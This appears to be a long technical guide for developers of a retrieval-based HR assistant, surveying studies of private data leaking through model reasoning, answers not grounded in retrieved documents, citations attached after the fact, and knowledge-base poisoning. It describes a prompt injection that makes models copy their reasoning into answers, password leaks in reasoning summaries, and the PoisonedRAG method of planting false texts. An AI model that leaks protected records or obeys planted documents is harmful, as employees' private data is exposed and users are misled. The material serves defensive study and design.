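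Letting this model reason reduces how often Marta receives protected data if she sees only the answers, but increases it if she can also open the reasoning. If the application logs everything, the log contains a protected record for 65 of every 100 such requests.

The program's counts are probably low. Two other models checked a sample of the replies and found more leaks in the reasoning, partly because they counted mentions that the program deliberately ignored, such as a diagnosis the user had already named in the question.

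### Longer reasoning

Green and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed the length of the reasoning. They made three models reason for a fixed number of tokens. If a model ended its reasoning early, they replaced the closing tag with a phrase such as "Wait," to make it continue. At the limit, they closed the reasoning and let the model answer.

Increasing the reasoning length from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the privacy score of the answers by 9.85 points on average, but the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by 12.35 points. The models also became less useful because they withheld data they should have shared. Utility fell by 7.8 points for R1-Qwen-14B and 3.5 points for R1-Llama-70B, two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Green and colleagues suggest that each added "Wait" made the model reconsider and become more cautious. Models that reason at length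 without such interruptions may behave differently.

Switching reasoning off avoids most of this text, but it reduced utility by 10.75 points on average. Green and colleagues did this by giving the model an already finished reasoning block, but the model sometimes kept reasoning in the answer despite the closing tag.

### How hidden text gets out

Models also leak reasoning into their final answers in normal use. Green and colleagues searched the final answers for phrases that typically begin a model's reasoning, such as "Okay," and "I need to". On average, 5.55% of answers contained reasoning. The rate was 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.4% for s1, the worst model. These figures are estimates because an ordinary answer can also begin with "Okay". They also include leaked reasoning that contains no private data.

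In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age to a restaurant. It then started reasoning again and wrote that the user was 41. A filter that removes everything between the think tags would miss this text because it comes after the closing tag. A connector that sorts the reply into typed blocks would probably label it as answer text.

An attacker can also try to make the model copy its reasoning into the answer. Green and colleagues tested a simple prompt injection that does this and compared it with a similar attempt to extract the system message, which contained the user's profile. The extracted reasoning contained at least one private field that the extracted system message did not in 24.7% of cases on average, and in 49.5% for s1.1. Hiding the reasoning field from the browser does not stop this attack, because the reasoning is in the answer itself.

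Some providers return a summary instead of the raw reasoning, but summaries can leak too. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) built 500 scenarios in which the system message contains a secret and a password. The model must reveal the secret only to a user who gives the password, and must never reveal the password itself. A program checked the output for exact copies of both.

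When users asked for the secret without the correct password, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed neither the secret nor the password in its final answers. However, the reasoning summaries that Google's service returned with those answers often contained the password. In one scenario, the secret was the title of a campfire story, and the user claimed to have forgotten the password. The model politely refused, but the summary contained both the title and the password. An application that hides raw reasoning but displays summaries would have shown the user both.

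Reasoning did not reliably make the models better at applying the password rule. Qwen3 8B became more than seven points worse at refusing unauthorised requests when it reasoned. Sam and colleagues recommend checking the password with ordinary code, and suggest that the model perhaps shouldn't have access to the secret.

### Reasoning that returns in the next turn

A record can also remain in the conversation history after it is removed from the system message. Otroshi Shahreza looked at conversations in which the first answer withheld the target's record but the reasoning contained it. For the second turn, he removed the record from the system message and left the earlier reasoning in the history. The user then asked what the model had found.

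Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 second-turn answers, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22 and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The other four models never did. The record appeared more often in the second turn's reasoning, in 29 of 107 conversations with Qwen3 8B and 8 of 22 with Apertus 8B. Some of these samples are small, so the differences between models are uncertain.

The result matters for applications that search again for each question. Suppose one of Marta's questions retrieves Piotr's file by mistake, and a corrected filter excludes it from the next search. If the application resends old reasoning, as LlamaIndex's Ollama connector does, Piotr's data may still be in the prompt, because correcting the filter doesn't change conversations that are already stored.

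### Sensitive conclusions from harmless tool results

In the experiments described so far, the prompt contained the private data as a field that a program could search for. An agent can also infer something private from several results that reveal nothing by themselves. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report.

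One tool returns a restaurant charge, and another returns a calendar entry for a lunch. A contact card identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a question about whether non-compete agreements are valid. Together, these suggest that the employee is looking for another job. The assistant includes this inference in the report, which goes to the employee's manager. There is no attacker, and a metadata filter would not help, because the employee is allowed to see all four results.

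In the formal definition, *I* is the user's request, *S* is a sensitive conclusion that the task doesn't require, and ⊢ means "supports with high confidence". No single tool result *o* supports the conclusion, but some set *M* of at least two results does:

(*I*, {*o*}) ⊬ *S* for every *o*, and (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S* for some *M*

Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such tasks, each with six tools and stored results. The model selected tools based on their descriptions, received the results and wrote an answer. A judging model assessed whether the answer completed the task and whether it revealed the conclusion, and a second model reviewed those assessments.

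With reasoning off, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion, which the tasks did not need, in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Every task contained a sensitive conclusion by design, so these figures don't estimate how often agents reveal one in ordinary work.

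Four of the models also ran with reasoning on, for a total of 4,000 replies:

| Where the conclusion appeared | Replies |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 2,855 |
| Reasoning only | 440 |
| Answer only | 402 |
| Neither | 303 |

The first three rows add up to 3,697 exposed replies, or 92.4%. Without reasoning, the same four models leaked private data in 89.4% of their answers. As with Qwen3 8B, answer leaks were lower with reasoning, at 81.4%, but overall exposure was higher. A monitor reading only the reasoning would miss the 402 answer-only leaks, about a tenth of the cases.

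A refusal can reveal a conclusion too. Otroshi Shahreza had the user ask whether the target had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. For most of the other people without one, it answered with a plain "no". The model checked the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal was evidence of a diagnosis. With reasoning off, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 12% and 10%. Neither removing the reasoning from the reply nor filtering for names and numbers would hide this difference.

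### Instructions and anonymised reasoning

Otroshi Shahreza repeated the main test with an added instruction not to repeat any personal data in the reasoning. Hidden leaks did not fall significantly for any of the seven models tested this way. For Qwen3 8B they went from 22% to 23%. The only significant change was an increase from 13% to 17% for Olmo 3 7B Think. Green and colleagues' placeholder instruction also failed.

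Instructions had more effect on answers in the tool study. With reasoning on, the best of three privacy instructions was to include only what the task required. It reduced the share of answers that revealed the conclusion from 81.4% to 69.8%, while task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

Green and colleagues edited the model's reasoning instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Their method, RANA ("reason, anonymise, answer"), pauses generation when the model produces the tag that closes its reasoning. GPT-4o mini finds the private values in the reasoning, and a program replaces each with a placeholder. The model then continues from the edited text and writes its answer.

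On average, RANA raised the privacy of answers by 3.13 points and reduced utility by 8.13 points, but the results varied widely between models. With s1.1, privacy rose by 10 points and utility fell by only 3. With R1-Llama-70B, privacy rose by 3 points and utility fell by 15. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, privacy did not change.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers replaced a value in the reasoning with an equivalent one, such as "Female" with "Woman", and checked which version the model used in its answer. Most models tended to use the version from the prompt, and this tendency was strongest in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. RANA leaves the prompt unchanged, so a model that takes the value from there can still put it in the answer.

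The privacy gain of 3.13 points applies only to answers. RANA also removes every value that the detector finds in the reasoning, which matters more if people can read the reasoning or the application stores it. But a developer who only wants cleaner logs can let the model finish its answer without interruption and then anonymise the stored copy of the reasoning. This avoids the loss of utility but doesn't stop reasoning from spilling into the answer. It also depends on the detector, which may miss a paraphrase, such as "the operation that week" for Piotr's surgery.

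RANA itself is harder to add to a LangChain or LlamaIndex application. An ordinary model call generates the reasoning and the answer in one go, so the developer needs a model server that can pause between them and accept edited reasoning. Green and colleagues had to change the template that formats input for the DeepSeek models because the standard one deletes earlier reasoning.

### Training models to keep data private

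Training a model to reason can weaken its existing privacy protection. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt contained personal data and three examples of refusing to disclose such data, the ordinary models leaked data in 22.4% of their answers and the reasoning versions in 82.7%. When the three examples encouraged disclosure instead, the reasoning versions leaked slightly less often than the ordinary models, in 88.2% of answers compared with 96.5%. The reasoning versions had therefore mainly become worse at following protective examples. The study measured only final answers, so the effect on the reasoning text is unknown.

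General alignment training doesn't necessarily restore the protection. Otroshi Shahreza tested Apertus 8B after each stage of its training. Exposure was 88% after the first stage and stayed between 87% and 91% afterwards, even though the last stage trained the model to follow a charter that calls for protecting personal information.

Qiao and colleagues trained models to avoid the leaks in their tool tasks, using a method called TOP-Align. It first trains a model on complete answers that leave out the sensitive conclusion, then on pairs of answers so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. On 500 new tasks, TOP-Align reduced answer leaks from Qwen3 32B from 78.4% to 64.8%, while task completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%. The best instruction reduced leaks to 74.0% on the same tasks. They ran this test with reasoning off, so the improvement may not extend to reasoning text.

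Otroshi Shahreza suggests that protecting the reasoning may require training designed for that purpose. He refers to *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Haritz Puerto and colleagues about controlling what models generate in their reasoning text. Puerto also worked on *Leaky Thoughts*.

A developer who uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it but can control what it receives. For Marta's question, the leave-balance tool could return her balance and a standard reason code such as "cover needed", without the manager's comment about Piotr's surgery. Limiting the data this way is harder for the twelve HR officers, whose work requires the full records, so their reasoning logs will contain private data even when every answer is appropriate.

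## Answers that ignore the documents: LlamaIndex query engines and LangChain retrieval agents

The HR assistant is supposed to answer from the company's own documents, but it can fail to do so even without an attacker. The model may rely on what it learned in training, or on a document that is related to the question but doesn't answer it, and the reader may not be able to tell from the answer.

### One answer, sentence by sentence

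Marta asks whether she can carry unused leave into next year and when she must take it. The search returns the carry-over policy, a wiki page on planning leave in the warehouse and two pages on other subjects. A separate policy sets the deadline at 30 June, but the search misses it. The assistant replies with three sentences:

| Sentence | True? | Supported by a retrieved document? | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
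| You may carry five days into next year. | Yes | Yes | The carry-over policy |
| You must take them by 31 March. | No | No | The wiki page, which gives no deadline |
| Your manager has to approve the dates. | Yes | No | None |

Retrieval succeeded for the first half of Marta's question but failed for the second. The wiki page is about leave, so it is relevant, but it doesn't contain the deadline. The third sentence of the answer is correct, but the retrieved documents don't support it. The second sentence is the only false one, yet its citation makes it look better supported than the third.

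A claim is grounded only if the documents support it and it depends on them. The table shows only whether the documents support a claim. Many employers allow five days, so the model might have written the first sentence without the policy. To find out, a developer can change "five" to "six" in a test copy of the policy and ask again. If the answer is still five, it did not come from the policy.

A grounded answer can also be false. If the search had returned an old policy that allowed eight days, "eight" would have been a grounded but wrong answer to Marta's question.

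### Two designs compared

A LlamaIndex query engine always runs a search, whereas the model in a LangChain retrieval agent decides whether to call the search tool. The table compares the default prompts in LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* (August 2026) with the agent in LangChain's *Build a custom RAG agent with LangGraph* (October 2026).

| Step | LlamaIndex query engine | LangChain agent |
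|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | Always searches | The model answers directly or requests a search |
| Write the query | Uses the question as asked | The model writes it |
| Check the documents | No check in the example | A second model call grades them as relevant or not |
| If they are irrelevant | Continues | Another call rewrites the question, and the agent returns to the first step |
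| Write the answer | From the context "and not prior knowledge" | From the context, or "I do not know" |
| Check the answer | No check in the example | No check in the example |

For chat models, LlamaIndex adds a system message that tells the model always to answer from the context and never to refer to it directly. Neither prompt covers the case where the context doesn't contain the answer. If a later call adds more retrieved text, a third prompt includes the existing answer and tells the model to rewrite it or, when in doubt, repeat it. The model can therefore keep repeating an unsupported first answer through several irrelevant documents.

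LlamaIndex tried the default prompts on an essay by the programmer Paul Graham. Asked who Joe Biden was, GPT-4o mini replied that the provided information had no details about him. This was correct, although it broke the rule against mentioning the context. LlamaIndex then changed the prompts to invite the model to use its own knowledge as well, and the model answered the same question with a biography. It described Biden as president since January 2021 and gave no end date, although his term ended in January 2025. The prompt therefore affects the answer, but one question isn't enough to tell how reliably the default prompts work.

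The "not prior knowledge" wording also doesn't cover everything built with LlamaIndex. In *If I ask "Why is the sky blue" to a*, an undated thread on LlamaIndex's community forum, a developer asked a chat engine connected to an insurance document why the sky is blue, and it explained how air scatters light. A reply pointed out that some chat engines have no prompt template and suggested adding a system message. LangChain uses the same wording in an older chain, documented in its *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL* for the langchain-classic package. The October 2026 agent doesn't use it.

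That agent has three gaps. If the model answers directly in the first step, the graph ends, and the grader never runs. After a failed search, the agent returns to that same step, so the model can answer from training knowledge then too. The grader also accepts any text with keywords or meaning related to the question, so it would accept the wiki page for Marta's question about the deadline.

LangChain's sample output shows that a model can use other knowledge in its answer even when a retrieved document has been accepted. The retrieved text is a single sentence naming two types of reward hacking, a failure in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. The model's answer names both types, then adds a definition of reward hacking that is reasonable but not grounded in the retrieved text.

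### Skipped searches and rewritten questions

A model's training data includes many leave policies, so the model can write a fluent answer about carry-over without searching. Some training methods encourage this. *SAAS* (2026) describes several that penalise unnecessary searches, including one that rewards a model for using its own knowledge first and searching only if that is insufficient. Skipping the search saves time on general-knowledge questions, but a model can't learn this company's deadline from other companies' policies.

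Tests can miss answers that ignore the documents. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses a model to judge whether an agent answered before it had enough evidence, but the judge may not count an error if the final answer is correct, so a lucky guess about Marta's leave could pass.

Rewriting the question creates a different risk, because the rewrite can drop a condition. "Can I carry over days I couldn't take because I was ill?" might become "annual leave carry-over rules", which retrieves the general five-day policy and misses the one on sickness. But some follow-up questions need rewriting. If Marta asks about carry-over and then types "And for part-timers?", the second message is useless as a search query. LangChain's *Conversational RAG*, from its older JavaScript documentation, explains why an application needs the conversation to interpret such a question.

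The October 2026 agent limits this damage by using the first message in its state, the user's original question, for both grading and answering. This works in the tutorial, where each run contains one question. If a developer added checkpoints but left this code unchanged, the first message would be the first of the whole conversation. Marta's second question could then retrieve the right policy, and the final call would use it to answer her first question again. This is inferred from the code and was not tested.

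### Similarity cutoffs

A similarity cutoff removes documents that score below a chosen value, so a search can return fewer than *k*. LangChain sets up its search tool without one. The scores below are invented, with *k* = 4 and a cutoff of 0.75:

| Question | Document | Score | Contains the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if I fall ill during my leave? | Booking annual leave | 0.78 | No | Kept |
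| | Sickness absence | 0.71 | Yes | Removed |
| | Public holidays | 0.66 | No | Removed |
| | Parking permits | 0.52 | No | Removed |
| Does the company pay for childcare on night shifts? | Night-shift allowance | 0.79 | No | Kept |
| | Parental leave | 0.74 | No | Removed |
| | Swapping shifts | 0.69 | No | Removed |
| | Canteen hours | 0.58 | No | Removed |

The cutoff wrongly removes the only document that answers the first question, because that document uses the word "incapacity" while Marta wrote "fall ill". It also wrongly keeps the night-shift allowance document, which contains the right words but doesn't cover childcare.

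Lowering the cutoff to 0.70 would restore the sickness policy, but it would also let in the page on parental leave. Raising it to 0.80 would remove the night-shift page and leave both questions without any documents. No cutoff works for both questions, because the night-shift page scores higher than the sickness policy. A developer can only decide which error matters more, using real questions with known answers, and has to do this again after changing the embedding model.

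*Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) points out that when an ordinary search tool returns nothing, an agent can't easily tell whether the knowledge is absent or the query was poor. In the October 2026 LangChain code, an empty list of documents becomes an empty tool message, which the model has to interpret in its next call. Ordinary code can handle an empty list more safely by trying one broader search and, if that also finds nothing, telling Marta that it found no policy, without asking the model to write an answer.

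### Answers from insufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated two causes of wrong answers: the documents lacked the information, or the model failed to use it. For a question *Q* and a context *C*, they define:

*C* is sufficient for *Q* ⇔ there is a plausible answer *A′* to *Q* given the information in *C*

An outdated policy can be sufficient context because the definition doesn't require *A′* to be true, but the context must resolve any ambiguities. If a policy gives warehouse staff five days and office staff eight, the context is sufficient for Marta only if it also shows which rule applies to a warehouse planner.

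The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand and used them to test automatic raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Its precision and recall were both 93.5%, which means it accepted four insufficient contexts and rejected four sufficient ones. The researchers then used this rater on three sets of questions. In one, MuSiQue, it rated 55.4% of the contexts insufficient.

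Adding documents raised accuracy, but the models declined to answer, or abstained, less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context, useful or not, may make a model more confident. Wrong answers outnumbered abstentions in many of the tests, sometimes even when the context was sufficient.

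The models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these questions needed only a yes or no, and in other cases the model already had the answer or filled a gap between two retrieved facts. If Marta relies on such an answer to book a holiday, the company has given her advice that its documents don't support, even though the answer is correct.

These models date from 2024, but later ones have the same problem. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese and English, reports that many of them produced plausible but unsupported statements when the evidence was insufficient.

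### Conflicts with training knowledge

Sometimes the search finds the right document and the model answers from training anyway. How often this happens depends heavily on the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a passage with another, and models kept the answer from training in 47% of cases. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed them in 96% of cases. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A model should therefore be more likely to follow a clear, complete policy than a fragment that happens to contain the right number.

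Models can also trust a passage too much, so telling a model to prefer the documents helps only if the documents are right. In a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, cited in the same paper, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible conflicting passage.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were given passages with altered facts. The models accepted new values more readily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. RAG applications need the opposite, since developers often add search because facts change. If the result extends to workplace rules, models would have difficulty accepting a newly revised leave allowance, though the experiment didn't test company documents.

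### Citations added after the fact

A model can write an answer from training knowledge and then attach a document that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They separate a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document also influenced the model to write it. For a statement *s* and a set of retrieved documents *A*, a citation of document *a* is faithful if:

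*a* ∈ *A*, *a* supports *s*, and *a* causally affects *s*

The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations, on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real searches. The model first answered each question from five documents. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, typically two to four tokens, onto the end of another document and asked again. The phrase "Emperor penguin" alone gives no evidence that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin, so a model that had used the original document should still have cited it.

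When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for those it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63–70% of answers in which the original statement reappeared. The researchers also assumed, but did not verify, that the added phrase doesn't change how the model produces its answer.

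*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control without the copied phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then took four words from that answer and added them to the end of a television episode's plot summary. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

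For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the effect was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text. A rate measured on one collection may therefore not apply to another. These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and scoring, so they don't show that citations have improved.

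The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After the change, 79–90% of the answers still cited these passages somewhere, compared with all of them without the copied phrase. The high raw rate therefore reflected how the researchers had chosen the passages and does not measure post-rationalization.

The citations may also have moved because a model told to answer from the passages can reasonably cite a passage once it contains the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check by hand how often it applied. Either way, a citation in these tests shows where similar words appear, which is weaker evidence than most readers would assume.

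Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one was three points worse on RAGTruth. The test could have detected a change of about seven points but could have missed a smaller one.

### Forced searching and reading

A developer can remove the option to skip the search. In LangChain's October 2026 agent, this means changing one connection in the graph so that a direct answer leads to a search instead of ending the run. LangChain calls the fixed version two-step RAG, and the HR assistant already uses it. The drawback is an unnecessary search whenever somebody types "hello".

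Searching doesn't guarantee reading. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied agents whose search tool returned five short snippets and whose second tool opened the full passages. Some agents answered from the snippets alone. The researchers added a rule, enforced by code, that rejected any answer until the agent had opened at least one passage. With GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting and 1,000 questions in each set, the results were:

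| Question set | Wrong answers without opening a passage | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.3% | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 15.4% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | 51.5% | 34.2% | 43.6% |

Instructing the agents to read first made them skip reading less often but did not produce the same gain in accuracy. At the medium reasoning setting, where the agent already read more reliably, accuracy stayed the same on one question set and fell by 7 and 4 points on the other two, in tests of 100 questions each. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the instruction made some runs use up their allowed steps before finishing.

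When Roh and Han let Gemini 2.5 Flash use up to 1,024 reasoning tokens, the share of questions it answered without reading the documents rose on all three sets, by 5.7 to 42.6 percentage points, and accuracy fell. They recommend checking the logs first and using the rule only if an agent often answers without opening a document.

### Teaching the model to abstain

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it to. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this on small models with 1,000 questions and four versions of the context. In the misleading version, one passage gave a plausible wrong answer in place of the correct one, and the other four gave no answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A model can detect a missing deadline more easily than a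 false one, so planted documents, the subject of the next section, are also hard to stop this way.

A model can often answer part of a question instead of abstaining on all of it. Marta asked about both the number of days and the deadline, and the documents covered only the first. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests models on such questions, where they should answer one part and decline another. The HR assistant could do this by returning a separate result for each part.

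Training can make models abstain more, but it can also lower their answer accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two versions of Trust-Align, which researchers had trained to answer only from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the 3B model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the 7B model, largely because they declined questions that other models answered correctly. The loss may be smaller for a company that wants only grounded answers, because the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align had learned to avoid.

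Joren and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and decided separately whether to give its answer. They combined a sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and answered only if the combined score exceeded a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though with one model on MuSiQue the sufficiency label added nothing. They didn't reject every insufficient context, because many of the answers were correct anyway. The HR assistant's developer has more reason to reject them, since Marta can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one. The developer can set a higher threshold for questions about pay than for questions about parking.

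### Checking each claim

A support checker compares a finished answer with the documents. The cheapest kind compares embeddings, but "you may carry over five days" and "you may carry over ten days" have similar embeddings. A better kind uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text logically supports another. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) gives a formula for such a check. For retrieved documents *d* and answer sentences *r*ⱼ:

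risk = 1 − min over *j* of ( max over *d* of *P*(*d* entails *r*ⱼ) )

The formula finds the best document for each sentence, then scores the answer by its worst-supported sentence. If Marta's three sentences have best scores of 0.97, 0.08 and 0.20, the risk is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Averaging the three scores would give a risk of 0.58 and partly hide the invented deadline.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, 2026) breaks an answer into claims and labels each as entailed, contradicted or baseless. In Marta's answer, the first claim is entailed and the other two are baseless. The application could mark those two as unconfirmed or remove them, though removing them would delete the true statement about her manager along with the false deadline.

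Error rates depend heavily on how a test counts errors. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports both the share of claims that lack support and the share of answers with at least one such claim. If 5% of claims lack support and the errors are independent, an answer with six claims has a 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% chance of including an unsupported one. The study also reports a rate that counts only contradicted claims. Marta's answer would have no errors by that measure, because none of the retrieved documents mentions a deadline that could contradict 31 March.

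Checkers also make mistakes. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) measured how well a detector called Jev ranked unsupported answers above supported ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, Jev scored 0.880 when asked specifically about support and 0.788 when asked a general question. The model whose judgments it was monitoring, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted 91–97% of the claims in two other collections, so a small model may approve almost anything. Published error rates also depend on human labels, which can be incomplete. When Yu had the answers in existing test data relabelled, the new labels contained 1.68 times as many unsupported cases.

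A checker that is a language model also has training knowledge, so it might approve "31 March" because many companies use that date. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines models that must reconcile their own beliefs with a reference text when grading answers.

The checker's prompt can also introduce errors. Under LlamaIndex's *defaultFaithfulnessRefinePrompt*, described on an undated page from its TypeScript library, the checker must answer yes or no to whether some information is present in the context. If it has already answered "yes", it must keep that answer as it reads more text. This makes sense if the question is whether the information appears anywhere, but it means that a later document contradicting the information can't change the verdict.

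LangChain (November 2026) describes a variant in which a second agent grades the draft against the retrieved documents and the first agent revises it. This requires version 0.6.5 or later of LangChain's Deep Agents library. The agents stop when the draft passes or they reach a limit on attempts. The developer should decide what happens at that limit, because a draft that has failed every check shouldn't go to Marta as a normal answer.

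For short rules such as a leave deadline, the application can also show Marta the relevant sentence from the policy, with the policy's date, next to the model's answer. Code should copy that sentence from the stored document so that the model can't alter it. Marta could then see that the wiki page gives no deadline.

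## False documents planted in the knowledge base: the PoisonedRAG experiment

Showing Marta the policy sentence behind an answer helps only if the company wrote that sentence. Suppose a colleague who wants more leave adds a page to the staff wiki saying warehouse staff may carry over ten days, although the policy allows five. Marta's search retrieves the page, and the assistant tells her she may carry over ten days.

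This answer can be grounded and faithfully cited, and a support checker would approve it. These checks compare the answer with the documents, so they can't detect a false document. The colleague needed no access to the model, the prompt or Marta's account to decide what she reads.

### What the attacker needs

Later studies of this kind of knowledge poisoning build on the experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it, and can add a few texts to the collection but can't read the collection or query the language model. The attacker has no access to the embedding model in the black-box setting but has a copy of it in the white-box setting, which is realistic if the application uses a public model.

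Let *D* be the collection, Γ the planted texts and *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ) the *k* texts that a search for question *Q* returns. The attacker wants the model to give the false answer *R*:

LLM(*Q*, *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for each planted text *P*:

- Retrieval condition: *P* ∈ *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ)
- Generation condition: LLM(*Q*, {*P*}) = *R*

The retrieval condition requires the search to return *P*. In the earlier example about falling ill during leave, the fourth document scored 0.52. With *k* = 4 and no similarity cutoff, a planted text scoring 0.53 would have replaced it. The generation condition requires the model to answer *R* when *P* is the only document it receives. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success, because the search may also return genuine documents that contradict *P*.

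Neither condition is enough alone. On Natural Questions, texts that met only the retrieval condition always reached the prompt, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions. Texts optimised only to steer the model never reached the prompt, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 2% of the questions.

### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from several texts) and MS-MARCO (which draws on web pages). They had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each question for the attack to target. They planted five texts per question, and the application retrieved five texts for each question. An attack succeeds if the model's reply contains the targeted wrong answer. The table shows the black-box results.

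| Question set | Texts in the collection | Correct without attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success (PaLM 2) | Attack success (GPT-4) | Planted texts among the five retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% | 4.8 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% | 5.0 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 92% | 4.5 |

Knowing the embedding model barely helped. With PaLM 2, white-box success was 97%, 94% and 90%.

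The attack is less surprising than the size of the collection suggests. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but they made up 96% of what the model read on average, so there was almost no genuine evidence to contradict them. When the application retrieved 50 texts instead, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that only about a tenth of those texts were planted.

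The attack also worked on more elaborate applications. Zou and colleagues tested CRAG, a RAG method that uses a separate model to assess the retrieved texts, much as LangChain's October 2026 agent grades documents for relevance. The attack succeeded for 74–78% of questions because the planted texts were relevant. Against a ReAct agent, the rates were 72%, 58% and 52%. These may be lower because the agent writes its own search queries, which are harder to predict than the user's question.

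A developer is unlikely to find the planted texts by testing the application with ordinary questions. In the black-box setting, they appeared in the results for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers.

### Single documents and knowledge graphs

Newer attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested another single-document attack on an application built with LangChain, using four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. These rates matched the best rival attack under the same one-document limit or exceeded it by up to 11 percentage points.

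Lu and colleagues indexed only a small part of each collection, though. The planted texts competed with at most 127 genuine passages on Natural Questions, 200 on HotpotQA and 9,139 on MS-MARCO, and planted texts are easier to retrieve when they have fewer competitors. The HR assistant has 10,000 documents, so MS-MARCO is the closest match in size, and its result was the lowest of the three. They tested no defences, and by default the model that wrote the planted texts also judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

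In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) planted texts written with the older PoisonedRAG method in an application that retrieved 50 documents and used GPT-3.5 Turbo. With one planted text per question, the attack never succeeded in 100 attempts. It succeeded in 47% of attempts with two texts and 66% with five.

In graph-based retrieval, a model extracts people, things and the relations between them from the documents, and the application links these into a graph. A search returns parts of the graph instead of the original texts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *KEPo* that the success of earlier poisoning attacks fell by up to 80% in such systems. The planted claims had few links to the rest of the graph, so they formed small, isolated groups that ranked low in searches.

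Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for graphs, and report that it succeeded more often than the earlier methods on both graph-based and ordinary retrieval. Their attacker can also question the application and read its answers, as every employee can with the HR assistant. A graph may stop planted texts written for ordinary retrieval, but a developer can't rely on it once attackers know the application uses one.

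### How realistic the assumptions are

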